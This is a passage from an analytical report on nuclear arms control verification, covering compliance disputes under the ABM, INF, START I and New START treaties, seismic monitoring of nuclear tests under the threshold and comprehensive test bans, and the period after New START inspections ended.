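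In 1987 three members of the US Congress visited the site. They largely agreed that the radar would be poor at missile defence, but said its location and direction conflicted with the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for watching space, and Soviet representatives had to concede this point in the commission.

Moscow suggested freezing construction of the Krasnoyarsk radar or converting it to another purpose, but Washington insisted on complete dismantlement. A draft telegram for the ABM Treaty's 1988 review conference, published in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, contained instructions for the American delegation to seek the removal of that radar and of others at Gomel, in Belarus. The delegation was to record the American position but "refrain from entering into negotiations" on the outstanding issues.

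American officials reportedly warned Moscow that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. In September 1989, six years after the Americans first raised the issue, Gorbachev agreed in a letter to President Bush to dismantle the radar, and the Soviet government admitted the violation.

The commission had helped the two sides agree on the facts, but Gorbachev's wish for a new treaty decided the outcome. Podvig and Woolf give some credit to American firmness, though they accept that the demands may have been too harsh. They also point out that the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout, so Moscow still had something to gain by complying. The case is also a partial exception to the warning about publicity, because the Soviet Union gave way even though Washington had made the charge public five years earlier.

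### The red box

The START I dispute was almost the reverse, because this time both governments preferred not to find a violation.

In the early 2000s Russia was retiring its old multiple-warhead ICBMs, and the only new ICBM it was producing, the Topol-M, carried one warhead. Russia therefore faced a steep fall in the number of warheads it could deliver. START I barred both sides from increasing the number of warheads on an existing type of missile. It also required a new type to differ substantially from existing ones, so that neither side could avoid the rule by renaming a missile.

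In 2007 Russia flight-tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Russia's own declaration contained the evidence, so discovering this took no intelligence work. Podvig and Woolf think it would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not have deployed otherwise.

The United States never raised it as a compliance concern. Instead, the commission worked out how inspectors could tell the RS-24 from the Topol-M. START I normally required a visible difference related to what the weapon could do, as SALT II had for bombers, but the two missiles were essentially identical. By 5 December 2007 the two sides had agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or in a similar way, and that the missile's canister would have a removable front section painted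 red.

The red box let inspectors count each missile under the right heading, but it did nothing about the extra warheads. A critic could fairly call this rewriting the treaty in private. In its defence, the alternative was probably a public quarrel, two years before START I was due to expire, over missiles that Russia was determined to build.

### The 9M729 cruise missile

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched cruise missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres and did not cover similar missiles on ships and aircraft. A country could test one of those permitted missiles from a fixed launcher on land, even to a long range, but could not then test or deploy the same missile on a mobile ground launcher.

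The United States concluded that Russia had violated the INF Treaty with the 9M729 missile. By the American account, Russia first tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and later tested it to a shorter range from a truck. Neither flight was a violation on its own, so the United States had to show that both tests used the same type of missile. Its inspection rights under the treaty had ended in 2001, so it relied on its own sensors and other intelligence.

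The dispute moved slowly:

- May 2013: American officials begin raising the issue privately with senior Russian officials.
- January 2014: Washington informs its NATO allies, and The New York Times reports it.
- Later in 2014: the State Department publishes the accusation, and President Obama writes to President Putin proposing talks.
- Late 2016: the Special Verification Commission holds its first formal meeting on the subject.
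- Late 2017: the United States names the missile publicly.
- November 2018: the US director of national intelligence describes the tests.
- December 2018: the United States declares Russia in material breach.
- 2 February 2019: the United States gives six months' notice, and on 2 August the treaty ends.

Russia denied the accusation and complained that it had seen no evidence. The State Department insisted that it had provided "more than enough information" for Russia to identify the missile, and Podvig and Woolf are almost certain that Russia could. But they also find that Washington did not formally tell Moscow the missile's designation or the nature of the violation for several years, and that it shared its detailed evidence with some NATO allies but never with Russia or the public. Outsiders had to guess which missile it was. *The INF Treaty and New START* (Schneider 2026), a collection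 of papers by an American critic of Russian compliance, reprints a 2014 article that called the weapon "almost certainly" the R-500. The United States later said that it was a different missile.

Russia said the missile from the fixed launcher was not the 9M729. Without access to either missile, nobody outside the two governments could test that claim. The treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range was also vague, and its inspections were designed for 1980s weapons.

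Mayhew and colleagues conclude that governments should take such concerns to a commission early and in private. That was good advice here, but Washington only partly followed it. It held about eight months of private talks before the story broke but did not use the commission until 2016. An earlier meeting probably would not have saved the treaty. The Obama administration wanted Russia to begin by admitting a violation, even an accidental one, and Putin's government would not. A senior Russian minister had called the treaty a "mistake" and a "Cold War relic" in 2007, and Putin had threatened to leave it that year. The Trump administration had its own doubts about the treaty. In 1989 Moscow had wanted START, but by 2018 neither government wanted much from the other that depended on settling the dispute.

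### Soviet and Russian complaints

The Soviet Union, in turn, argued that new American early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in Britain, violated the ABM Treaty because neither was on the edge of American territory. Podvig and Woolf think this complaint had some technical merit, but Moscow never managed to trade it for a concession on the Krasnoyarsk radar.

Russia accused the United States of violating the INF Treaty in three main ways: by using intermediate-range missiles as targets in missile defence tests, by flying armed drones, which Russia regarded as cruise missiles, and by placing defensive interceptors on land in the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. Washington denied that any of these was a violation. Russia had raised the first two charges by 2000 or 2001, well before the dispute over the 9M729, so it did not invent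 them in response. The Mk-41 complaint is the hardest to dismiss, because it concerned what the launcher could do, and the United States never satisfied Moscow about it.

In another dispute, Russia questioned in 2001 whether the United States had destroyed enough of the stages of one type of missile to satisfy START I.

The main Russian complaint under New START concerned conversion. A party could take a launcher or bomber out of the count by altering it so that it could no longer be used for nuclear weapons, and the United States met the 2018 limits partly by doing this. Russia rejected 56 of the converted submarine launchers and 41 of the converted B-52H bombers, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency. Russia claimed that the United States was 101 over the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, an excess of about 13 per cent, so it must have objected to four other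 items as well.

This number is much larger than any American inspectors are known to have found on the Russian side. But the United States had openly declared the conversions, and the argument was over whether the work went far enough. Russia was still disputing the American totals for September 2022, a few months before it suspended the treaty.

### How the breaches came to light

The table sets out the best-documented disputes. The last column gives the outcome, which does not always show who was right.

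| Dispute | Main evidence | Raised | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late dismantling of Soviet launchers | American intelligence and a Soviet admission | 1976 | Soviet Union caught up within months |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellites | 1983 | Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to dismantle it |
| Missiles leaving Votkinsk | American monitors at the gate | 1993 | New, narrower procedure for X-rays |
| RS-24 missile | Russian declaration and flight test | 2007 | Red box agreed the same year |
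| 9M729 missile | American intelligence | 2013 | INF Treaty ended in 2019 |
| Converted American launchers and bombers | American declarations | By 2018 | No settlement before Russia suspended New START |

The Votkinsk dispute began on 25 December 1993, when Russia shipped what it called a training model of a new silo missile and refused to let the American monitors use all their procedures on it. The State Department concluded that this and similar shipments broke several provisions of the INF Treaty. The two governments settled the dispute by limiting the monitors to "selective imaging" of the canister. Schneider objects that the settlement amended the treaty without the Senate's consent.

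National means of intelligence thus found the two violations that mattered most politically. Inspectors mostly found breaches of the inspection rules themselves, such as the refusal at Votkinsk or, in 2005, warhead covers that were too large. This is to be expected, since they went only to declared sites. Inspections may still be the reason that nobody is known to have cheated at a declared base.

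Mauricio Baker, then a researcher at Stanford University, gives the most favourable reading of the record. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), he finds "zero known major failures" in the strongest widely used verification systems, which for the superpowers were those of the INF Treaty, START I and New START. He counts only one alleged serious, secret violation under the three treaties, the 9M729 missile, and the United States detected it.

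The 9M729 is weaker evidence for this finding than it first appears. Russia developed the missile after the treaty's inspections had ended, so American intelligence detected it under conditions much like those of SALT, and that success is little evidence about the full system. Detection was also slow. Baker, drawing on the American intelligence director's account, estimates that the accusation came about five years after development began.

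He gives good reasons for not calling this a failure. It may have been impossible to identify the missile as a violation until late in its testing, and the tests continued for about two years after the first accusation. Five years after that accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles, less than a fifteenth of the number the Soviet Union had once had. The United States found out in time to respond, which meets the standard of adequate verification, but the treaty still collapsed.

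The phrase "known major failures" also leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. And Baker himself says that the systems are untested against the most serious kind of cheating, because neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than a ratified treaty allowed. That judgment may need revising, since Schneider reports that in 2026 the State Department said Russia had probably exceeded New START's main limits more than once in the previous few years. Inspections had stopped during the period covered by that charge, so it does not count against the system at full strength.

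Schneider reads the same history much more pessimistically. He lists five ways he believes Russia violated or evaded the INF Treaty. He also cites a bipartisan commission, set up by Congress, which concluded in 2023 that over the previous 20 years Russia had broken or not complied with almost every major arms control agreement the United States had joined. Much of this is compatible with Baker's finding, because Baker asks whether the United States noticed serious cheating, while Schneider's main complaint is that it noticed and did too little.

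### Would a neutral body have changed anything?

The best argument for a neutral body is that other governments would believe it. Baker suggests that this is why the IAEA investigates nuclear sites that intelligence agencies already know about. An intelligence agency has opaque methods and a national bias, so its accusation may not persuade other countries to impose penalties. In the 9M729 dispute, a trusted international staff could have examined the American evidence in confidence, asked Russia for its test records and reported whether the two missiles were the same. It could also have looked at the Mk-41 launchers. Russia could not then have dismissed the charge as a rival's unsupported accusation.

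Detection had not failed. Russia almost certainly knew which missile Washington meant, and the NATO allies that saw the evidence accepted it without an international finding. An inspectorate would have had to persuade the Russian government, which already knew the answer. It would also have needed the secret evidence that the United States would not give Russia, and access to missiles that Russia had no obligation to show.

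Credible findings by the IAEA did not bring North Korea or Iran back into compliance. In the early 1990s, inspectors found that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The finding started years of diplomacy, but North Korea still built a bomb. In Iran, the agency found uranium particles at three suspect sites. Iran struggled to explain them and did not cooperate enough for inspectors to learn the details.

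Agreed facts can still help when both sides want a settlement. The 1987 congressional visit to Krasnoyarsk partly served as a neutral inquiry, even though all three visitors were American, because they rejected a claim from each side. A neutral team might have done this sooner, but it probably could not have ended the dispute much earlier, since Soviet officials held out until START was at stake, even after conceding the technical point.

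A neutral body would have been most useful in the dispute over converted launchers. Russia and the United States disagreed about whether specific, declared alterations to submarines and bombers were sufficient, and engineers could have judged that without secret intelligence. An accepted ruling might have removed one of Russia's grievances before 2023. But Russia suspended the treaty mainly over the war in Ukraine, so it would probably have done so anyway.

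An outside judge could have done harm in the case of the RS-24. An impartial panel applying the text of START I would probably have had to rule that a Topol-M with extra warheads was still a Topol-M and therefore violated the treaty. The American government would then have had to act on a finding it had chosen not to make.

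## Detecting nuclear tests: from national seismometers to a shared network

The superpowers eventually accepted international monitoring of one of their military activities, nuclear testing. For more than thirty years before that, they monitored each other's tests using only national technical means. The 1963 treaty, which followed the failed bargaining over inspections, let them test only underground. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the nuclear powers did the monitoring that followed themselves. They tracked each other's programmes and watched for tests by other countries, and other governments seemed satisfied with this. An explosion in the air was fairly easy to detect because it gives off a distinctive flash and spreads radioactive debris across borders.

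In 1974 the two countries also limited the size of underground tests, so their analysts had to measure explosions thousands of kilometres away as well as detect them.

### The 150-kiloton limit

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT), about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to a Russian account, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), negotiators drafted the text in about three weeks and printed it on treaty paper with a blank space for the yield limit.

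*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight, Washington sent word that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismometers outside the testing country could have monitored any of these limits, so verification did not decide the number. The highest limit interfered least with American weapons design. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, because large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on an Arctic island.

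The limit took effect in April 1976, and until then the United States tested warheads of two to seven times the permitted yield. American officials assumed that the Soviet Union did the same. A companion treaty applied the limit to explosions for civil engineering, such as excavation. Both treaties allowed one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause. The US Senate did not approve either treaty until 1990, but both governments said before then that they were complying.

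### Turning a tremor into kilotons

An underground explosion sends out P waves, pulses of pressure that travel through the Earth as sound travels through air. Seismologists measure the height of the first few swings on the recording, correct it for distance, and take the logarithm to get the magnitude, so an increase of one unit means ten times as much ground motion. To convert magnitude into yield, they need a formula based on past explosions of known size, and American analysts had derived theirs mainly from tests in Nevada.

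The rock under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock under the main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produces a stronger signal abroad. American scientists saw a similar effect in 1965, when the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test on an Alaskan island.

Take a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons. One widely used formula for the Soviet site, which *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions* (2009) quotes, is

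magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log(yield)

The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude is 6.08. The formula for large Nevada tests in Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, is

log(yield) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95

For a magnitude of 6.08, this gives a log yield of 2.65, or about 450 kilotons. An analyst who used the Nevada formula without correction would have accused the Soviet Union of testing at three times the limit. Another formula, from Murphy, Bennett and Barker's *An Analysis of the Seismic Source Characteristics of Explosions*, gives about 400 kilotons for the same magnitude.

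The remedy is to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. The table shows how much the result of this legal test depends on the size of the correction.

| Correction | Corrected magnitude | Apparent yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.08 | About 450 kilotons |
| 0.2, the American government's choice in 1977 | 5.88 | About 250 kilotons |
| 0.4, the least that Evernden and Marsh thought the evidence supported | 5.68 | About 140 kilotons |

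### Accusations of cheating

When the 150-kiloton limit took effect, the US Air Force centre that monitored Soviet tests began reporting yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates should be lowered. But it recommended only about half the reduction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating any Soviet test. As a result, tests near the limit were likely to look like violations. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

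The estimates also had random errors. In the 1970s officials described American methods as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been as large as 300. That was possible but very unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below.

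Repeated cheating would have been even harder to hide. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test had about a one in five chance of measuring 150 kilotons or less, but the chance that five such tests would all do so was only about one in 2,500. The Nixon and Ford administrations reasoned along these lines and considered accuracy to a factor of two adequate. Analysts could also have reduced the error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Three independent methods, each accurate to a factor of two, would together have been accurate to a factor of 1.5.

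van der Vink and Paine, who favoured a complete test ban, concluded that every Soviet test was within the expected scatter for a country that kept to the limit. Evernden and Marsh found nearly the same by a different route. They used surface waves, which rock like Nevada's hardly weakens, and got yields for Soviet tests three to four times smaller than the uncorrected Nevada formula did. But even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests since 1978 came out at between 155 and 195 kilotons. The two men saw three possible explanations: these tests really were somewhat over the limit, the correction should have been larger still, or local rock or small errors in the formulas had distorted the results. The evidence could not rule out a few tests slightly over the limit, but it gave little support to the claim of large violations.

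Better data would have settled much of this earlier. The 1974 treaty required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct part of its test sites, but only after ratification. Some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved its measurements. The two governments did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

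### The joint experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, which needed access to the test site. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed and shortened the cable, and they estimated the yield from how fast it shortened. An error of one metre in the distance to the bomb shifted the estimate for a 150-kiloton test by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be much better than well-calibrated seismology.

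That year each country exploded a device of between 100 and 150 kilotons at its own site while the other's scientists measured the yield there. The official results stayed secret, but Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, cites a press report that American equipment measured the Soviet test of 14 September at 115 kilotons and Soviet equipment measured it at 122. By the formula for the Soviet site, an explosion of this size has a magnitude of about 6.0. The uncorrected Nevada formula would put the yield at about 350 kilotons. Sykes and a colleague found that the on-site readings agreed with seismic formulas that allowed for the difference between the sites. This was the only Soviet test whose yield outsiders had measured on site, and it gave the Americans a direct check on their correction.

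The test in Nevada embarrassed CORRTEX's supporters. CORRTEX put the yield between 155 and 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation, while distant Soviet seismometers put it at 140, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the explosion was within the limit.

CORRTEX also could not detect secret tests, because technicians had to drill the hole for it beforehand. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that some colleagues welcomed this, hoping that time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban. He had worked on the policy himself, though delay was probably not the only motive. In September 1990, after the two sides had negotiated new verification protocols, the Senate approved both treaties unanimously. By then the administration had softened its charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

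Calibration remains a problem wherever a country has not shared the yields of its tests. Foreign seismologists who applied the formula for the Soviet site to India's tests of May 1998 estimated a yield of 12 kilotons. *On Yields of May 11, 1998 Indian explosions* argues that this formula does not suit Indian rock and that the yield was about 60 kilotons.

### A worldwide network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its members no longer need to check whether a test exceeded a limit, but they have to detect much weaker signals and tell them apart from thousands of earthquakes and mining blasts.

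For this purpose the treaty provides for the International Monitoring System (IMS), a network of sensors and laboratories in 89 countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, runs it. The planned numbers below come from *Progress in CTBT Monitoring Since its 1999 Senate Defeat* (Hafemeister, 2007).

| Facility | Planned | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | 50 | Waves through the ground |
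| Auxiliary seismic stations | 120 | The same, to refine the results |
| Infrasound stations | 60 | Very low sound from explosions in the air |
| Hydroacoustic stations | 11 | Sound travelling through the oceans |
| Radionuclide stations | 80 | Radioactive particles and gases |
| Radionuclide laboratories | 16 | Radioactivity in samples from the stations |

The organisation had certified 193 of the network's 337 facilities by the end of 2006 and 307, or 91 per cent, by February 2026. Hafemeister expected the last tenth to take many years because of difficult politics or geography.

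### From signal to suspect

Stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna over a dedicated communications network. Computers there produce a first list of events within about 20 minutes and longer lists after two, six and twelve hours. In 2006 the twelve-hour list averaged 122 events a day, of which analysts kept 76 for the reviewed bulletin.

The centre locates an event by comparing when its seismic waves reached different stations. P waves travel at about 8 kilometres a second near the top of the Earth's mantle, while S waves, which shake the ground sideways, travel at about 4.5. If the S waves reach a station 36 seconds after the P waves, the source is about 370 kilometres away. Distances from three stations can fix the location, and more stations reduce the error.

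The centre then screens out events that are unlikely to be explosions:

- Depth: an event more than 10 kilometres down is too deep for anyone to have drilled there.
- Place: about 70 per cent of detected events happen under the oceans. The centre rules them out unless hydroacoustic stations recorded the sound of an explosion.
- Type of wave: an explosion produces strong P waves and weak surface waves. If the P-wave magnitude is more than one unit higher than the surface-wave magnitude, the event stays on the list. By the formulas above, a 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have magnitudes of about 6.1 and 4.2.

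Surface waves from small explosions are often too weak to measure, so analysts compare P waves with S waves at nearby stations instead. Earthquakes, in which rock slides along a fault, make much stronger S waves than explosions do. The world has about 7,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 and about 60,000 above magnitude 3, so lowering the detection threshold gives analysts many more events to check.

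Seismic evidence can show that an event was an explosion but not that it was nuclear, because a large charge of ordinary explosives makes the same kind of waves. Radioactive xenon can show that it was nuclear if the gas escapes from the ground and the wind carries it to a station. This usually takes one to two weeks, and a well-sealed test may release nothing detectable.

### Who decides what happened

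The network exists to supply data to member states, which judge compliance themselves (CTBTO, 2025). By 2006 its data centre was supplying 808 users in 94 countries. A government without satellites can therefore examine the same recordings as the United States, which was impossible after the ambiguous flash over the South Atlantic in 1979.

The shared network did not replace national technical means. Much as the ABM Treaty did, Article IV of the treaty lets states use information from their own sensors, provided they gather it in keeping with international law. They can cite it, alone or with the network's data, when they request an on-site inspection.

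Under the treaty, an Executive Council of 51 members has 96 hours to decide on an inspection, which needs at least 30 votes in favour. Neither the accused state nor any great power has a veto, but 22 members can block an inspection by voting against or abstaining. The organisation's inspectors could search up to 1,000 square kilometres, equal to a circle about 18 kilometres in radius. The network often cannot locate small events that precisely when few stations record them.

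These inspection rules do not apply until the treaty enters into force, but the organisation is preparing for inspections. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, it planned a full-scale rehearsal in Namibia after a preparatory exercise in Hungary in 2024.

The countries that share the network also share its costs. By October 2007 the United States, the largest contributor, owed the organisation $24 million, compared with a total budget of $110 million that year, and had lost its vote in the preparatory commission. The US government was refusing to pay for preparations for inspections because it did not want the treaty to enter into force.

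### North Korea's six tests

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to the CTBTO (2026). Their magnitudes were about 4.1 in October 2006, 4.5 in 2009, 4.9 in 2013, 4.8 in January 2016, 5.1 in September 2016 and 6.1 in September 2017.

The 2006 test was the hardest to detect, with a yield of only about 0.6 kilotons, and little more than half the network's stations were certified at the time. Seismometers in Australia, Europe, North America and Asia recorded it. The clearest evidence that it was an explosion came from a station outside the network, at Mudanjiang in China, which China and the United States ran together. The station was 373 kilometres from the test, and two years earlier it had recorded an earthquake of the same magnitude 342 kilometres away. The explosion had strong P waves and weak S waves, while the earthquake had the opposite pattern.

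The American government said it detected radioactive debris two days after the explosion. The network's station at Yellowknife, in Canada, detected xenon 12 days after the explosion. National monitoring was faster, but anyone who doubted Washington could check the Canadian readings. The case was also politically easy because North Korea had already announced the test.

North Korea's 2017 test revived the old problem of estimating yield. For a magnitude of 6.1, the formula for the Soviet site gives about 160 kilotons and the Nevada formula gives about 470. Published estimates go up to about 250 kilotons. The difference has no legal importance under a treaty that bans every explosion, but it matters to anyone trying to judge North Korea's weapons.

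Shared data can also protect a country from a false accusation. In 1997 American officials mistook a seismic event under the Kara Sea, near Russia's Arctic test site, for a possible nuclear test. Hafemeister thought they would have avoided the mistake if more seismologists and stations had contributed to the analysis.

### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nur, its test site in the western desert. China denied it. An assistant secretary, Christopher Yeaw, later said the explosion occurred at 09:18 Greenwich time and had a magnitude of about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*.

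On 6 February Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said that its stations had detected nothing that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion". After more questions, the CTBTO (2026) added on 17 February that its network had recorded two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. The network can currently identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that. Floyd said that this data alone could not establish their cause.

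The two statements are compatible, but the earlier one could easily be read as clearing China, which the network could not do. A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an explosion of about 20 tonnes in hard rock, by the conversion a National Academies panel used in 2002. The signal could also have come from a much larger explosion muffled by a big underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. Sykes calculated that a fully muffled one-kiloton explosion in a Soviet salt deposit would have a magnitude of 2.61, compared with 4.46 for one in contact with the salt. On those figures, 2.75 could mean a fully muffled explosion of about 1.5 kilotons, though the rock at Lop Nur may behave differently.

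The 2002 panel thought that nobody could confidently hide an explosion above one or two kilotons by muffling it. Sykes found that the old Soviet cavities in salt could hide an explosion of at most seven or eight kilotons, and most of the sites were north of the Caspian Sea.

Outside experts could not settle the question. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that the recording came from one station, PS23 in Kazakhstan. Ben Dando of the Norwegian monitoring organisation NORSAR told NPR (Connecticut Public, 2026) that the ratio of the waves was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and he thought a natural event was still possible. The CTBTO's two estimated positions are about 60 kilometres apart, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) puts them well over 100 kilometres from the test site. Because the signal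 was so weak, these positions may be badly wrong. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing in satellite pictures that supported or disproved the charge.

The United States may have other intelligence that it has not published, but the public evidence does not prove a test. An inspection could have looked for a cavity or radioactive gas, but Floyd pointed out that the treaty's inspections cannot be used until it enters into force. Meanwhile, American scientists are trying to improve detection. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 1 October 2026) reported an experiment with conventional explosives meant to help the United States recognise muffled tests.

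### Why the treaty is not in force

By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But it still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires from states that had nuclear reactors when negotiators drafted it. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, though it promised not to test unless the United States did.

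The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could verify it. That objection has since weakened. Experts in the early 1990s expected the finished network to detect explosions down to about one kiloton. The 2002 panel thought it could detect and identify them down to 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America. But the panel assumed a complete and fully funded network, and the CTBTO's current figure is 0.5 kilotons. Smaller tests can still escape detection, but they are less useful for developing weapons.

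Other objections are unrelated to seismology. A government that wants to keep the option of testing will not ratify, however good the sensors are, and each of the nine states can wait for the others to ratify first.

Even without the treaty, the major nuclear powers have observed voluntary moratoria on explosive testing since the 1990s, but these are now in doubt. In late October 2025 President Trump told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with those of other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in their podcast episode *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department does not test nuclear weapons, and that the Energy Department tests them all the time in ways that need not involve a nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant explosions and others thought he meant missile flights. Statements by the vice president and the defense secretary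 did not clear this up.

Trump has repeated the idea several times since, according to the Kommersant interview *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, in which Floyd warned of a "domino effect" if any major power resumed testing. Russia has said it would follow the United States. Comănescu (2026) reports in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global. Rusia amenință cu un răspuns proporțional* that in November 2026 Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to the IAEA, called it essential that the nuclear powers keep to their moratoria. He also said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and promised "adequate and proportionate" countermeasures if another country went first.

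## Keeping count after inspections stop: New START since 2020

American and Russian officials did not inspect each other's bases during the last six years of New START, and their governments did not exchange data during the last three. Because inspections and data exchanges ended at different times, the American compliance reports from those years give some idea of what each had contributed.

### From a pandemic to expiry

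The dates below come mainly from the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* and the U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

- March 2020: both sides stop inspections because of the Covid-19 pandemic. They never resume them.
- February 2021: they extend the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed.
- August 2022: Russia refuses to restart inspections, complaining that its own inspectors do not have equal access to American sites.
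- November 2022: Russia calls off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission in Egypt. It later refuses to set a new date, citing American conduct over the war in Ukraine.
- January 2023: the State Department finds Russia in breach of the treaty for the first time, for refusing inspections.
- 21 February 2023: President Putin announces that Russia is suspending the treaty. A week later it stops sending data and notifications. The United States withholds its own data from 1 March and its notifications from 1 June.
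- 5 February 2026: the treaty expires.

Putin said Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies openly sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*. He still promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Washington replied that the suspension had no legal force and that Russia was still bound by the whole treaty.

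### Promises without checks

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did too. Washington did not respond. President Trump wanted China in any new agreement, though the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* quotes him saying he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". China refused to join, saying its forces were far smaller, and Russia said that wider talks would have to include Britain and France.

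American officials then contradicted one another. On 6 February the administration refused to keep abiding by the expired limits, The Washington Times (2026) reported. At about the same time, American envoys in Abu Dhabi had reportedly made a handshake agreement with the Russians to keep the limits for six months. Later that month Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such agreement and that the matter was "still in the President's hands", according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026). Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits only as long as the United States did, CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* reported. Schneider, who opposed the treaty, wrote in June that the United States still appeared to be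 observing the limits.

In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein pointed out that the handshake came without agreed definitions or verification, so each side could do much as it liked. For example, the United States had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each Ohio-class submarine to meet the treaty's limits, a change Lewis thought fairly easy to reverse. If the Navy reversed it, or sent submarines to sea with more warheads on each missile, Russia would probably not know. Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that both countries could add several hundred warheads to their existing missiles and bombers, though it would take time.

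By 5 August, six months after the treaty expired, the two governments were not in talks to replace it, and a source told Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. In October Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, called the situation "extremely dangerous", according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

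### What Washington could still judge

The table lists the American findings on Russia's warheads alongside the verification tools in use at the time. The finding for the end of 2022 comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the one for mid-2023 comes from Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. Both articles summarise State Department reports.

| Date | Tools still in use | American judgement |
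|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | National technical means (NTM), data exchanges, notifications | Russia probably under the limit of 1,550; any excess earlier in the year not militarily significant |
| Mid-2023 | NTM | No significant activity above the limits, but confidence "will diminish over time" |
| 2024 | NTM | High confidence of no large-scale breach; Russia probably close to the limit and possibly a little over it for part of the year |

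The department's 2026 charge of probable repeated breaches, which Schneider reported, went further.

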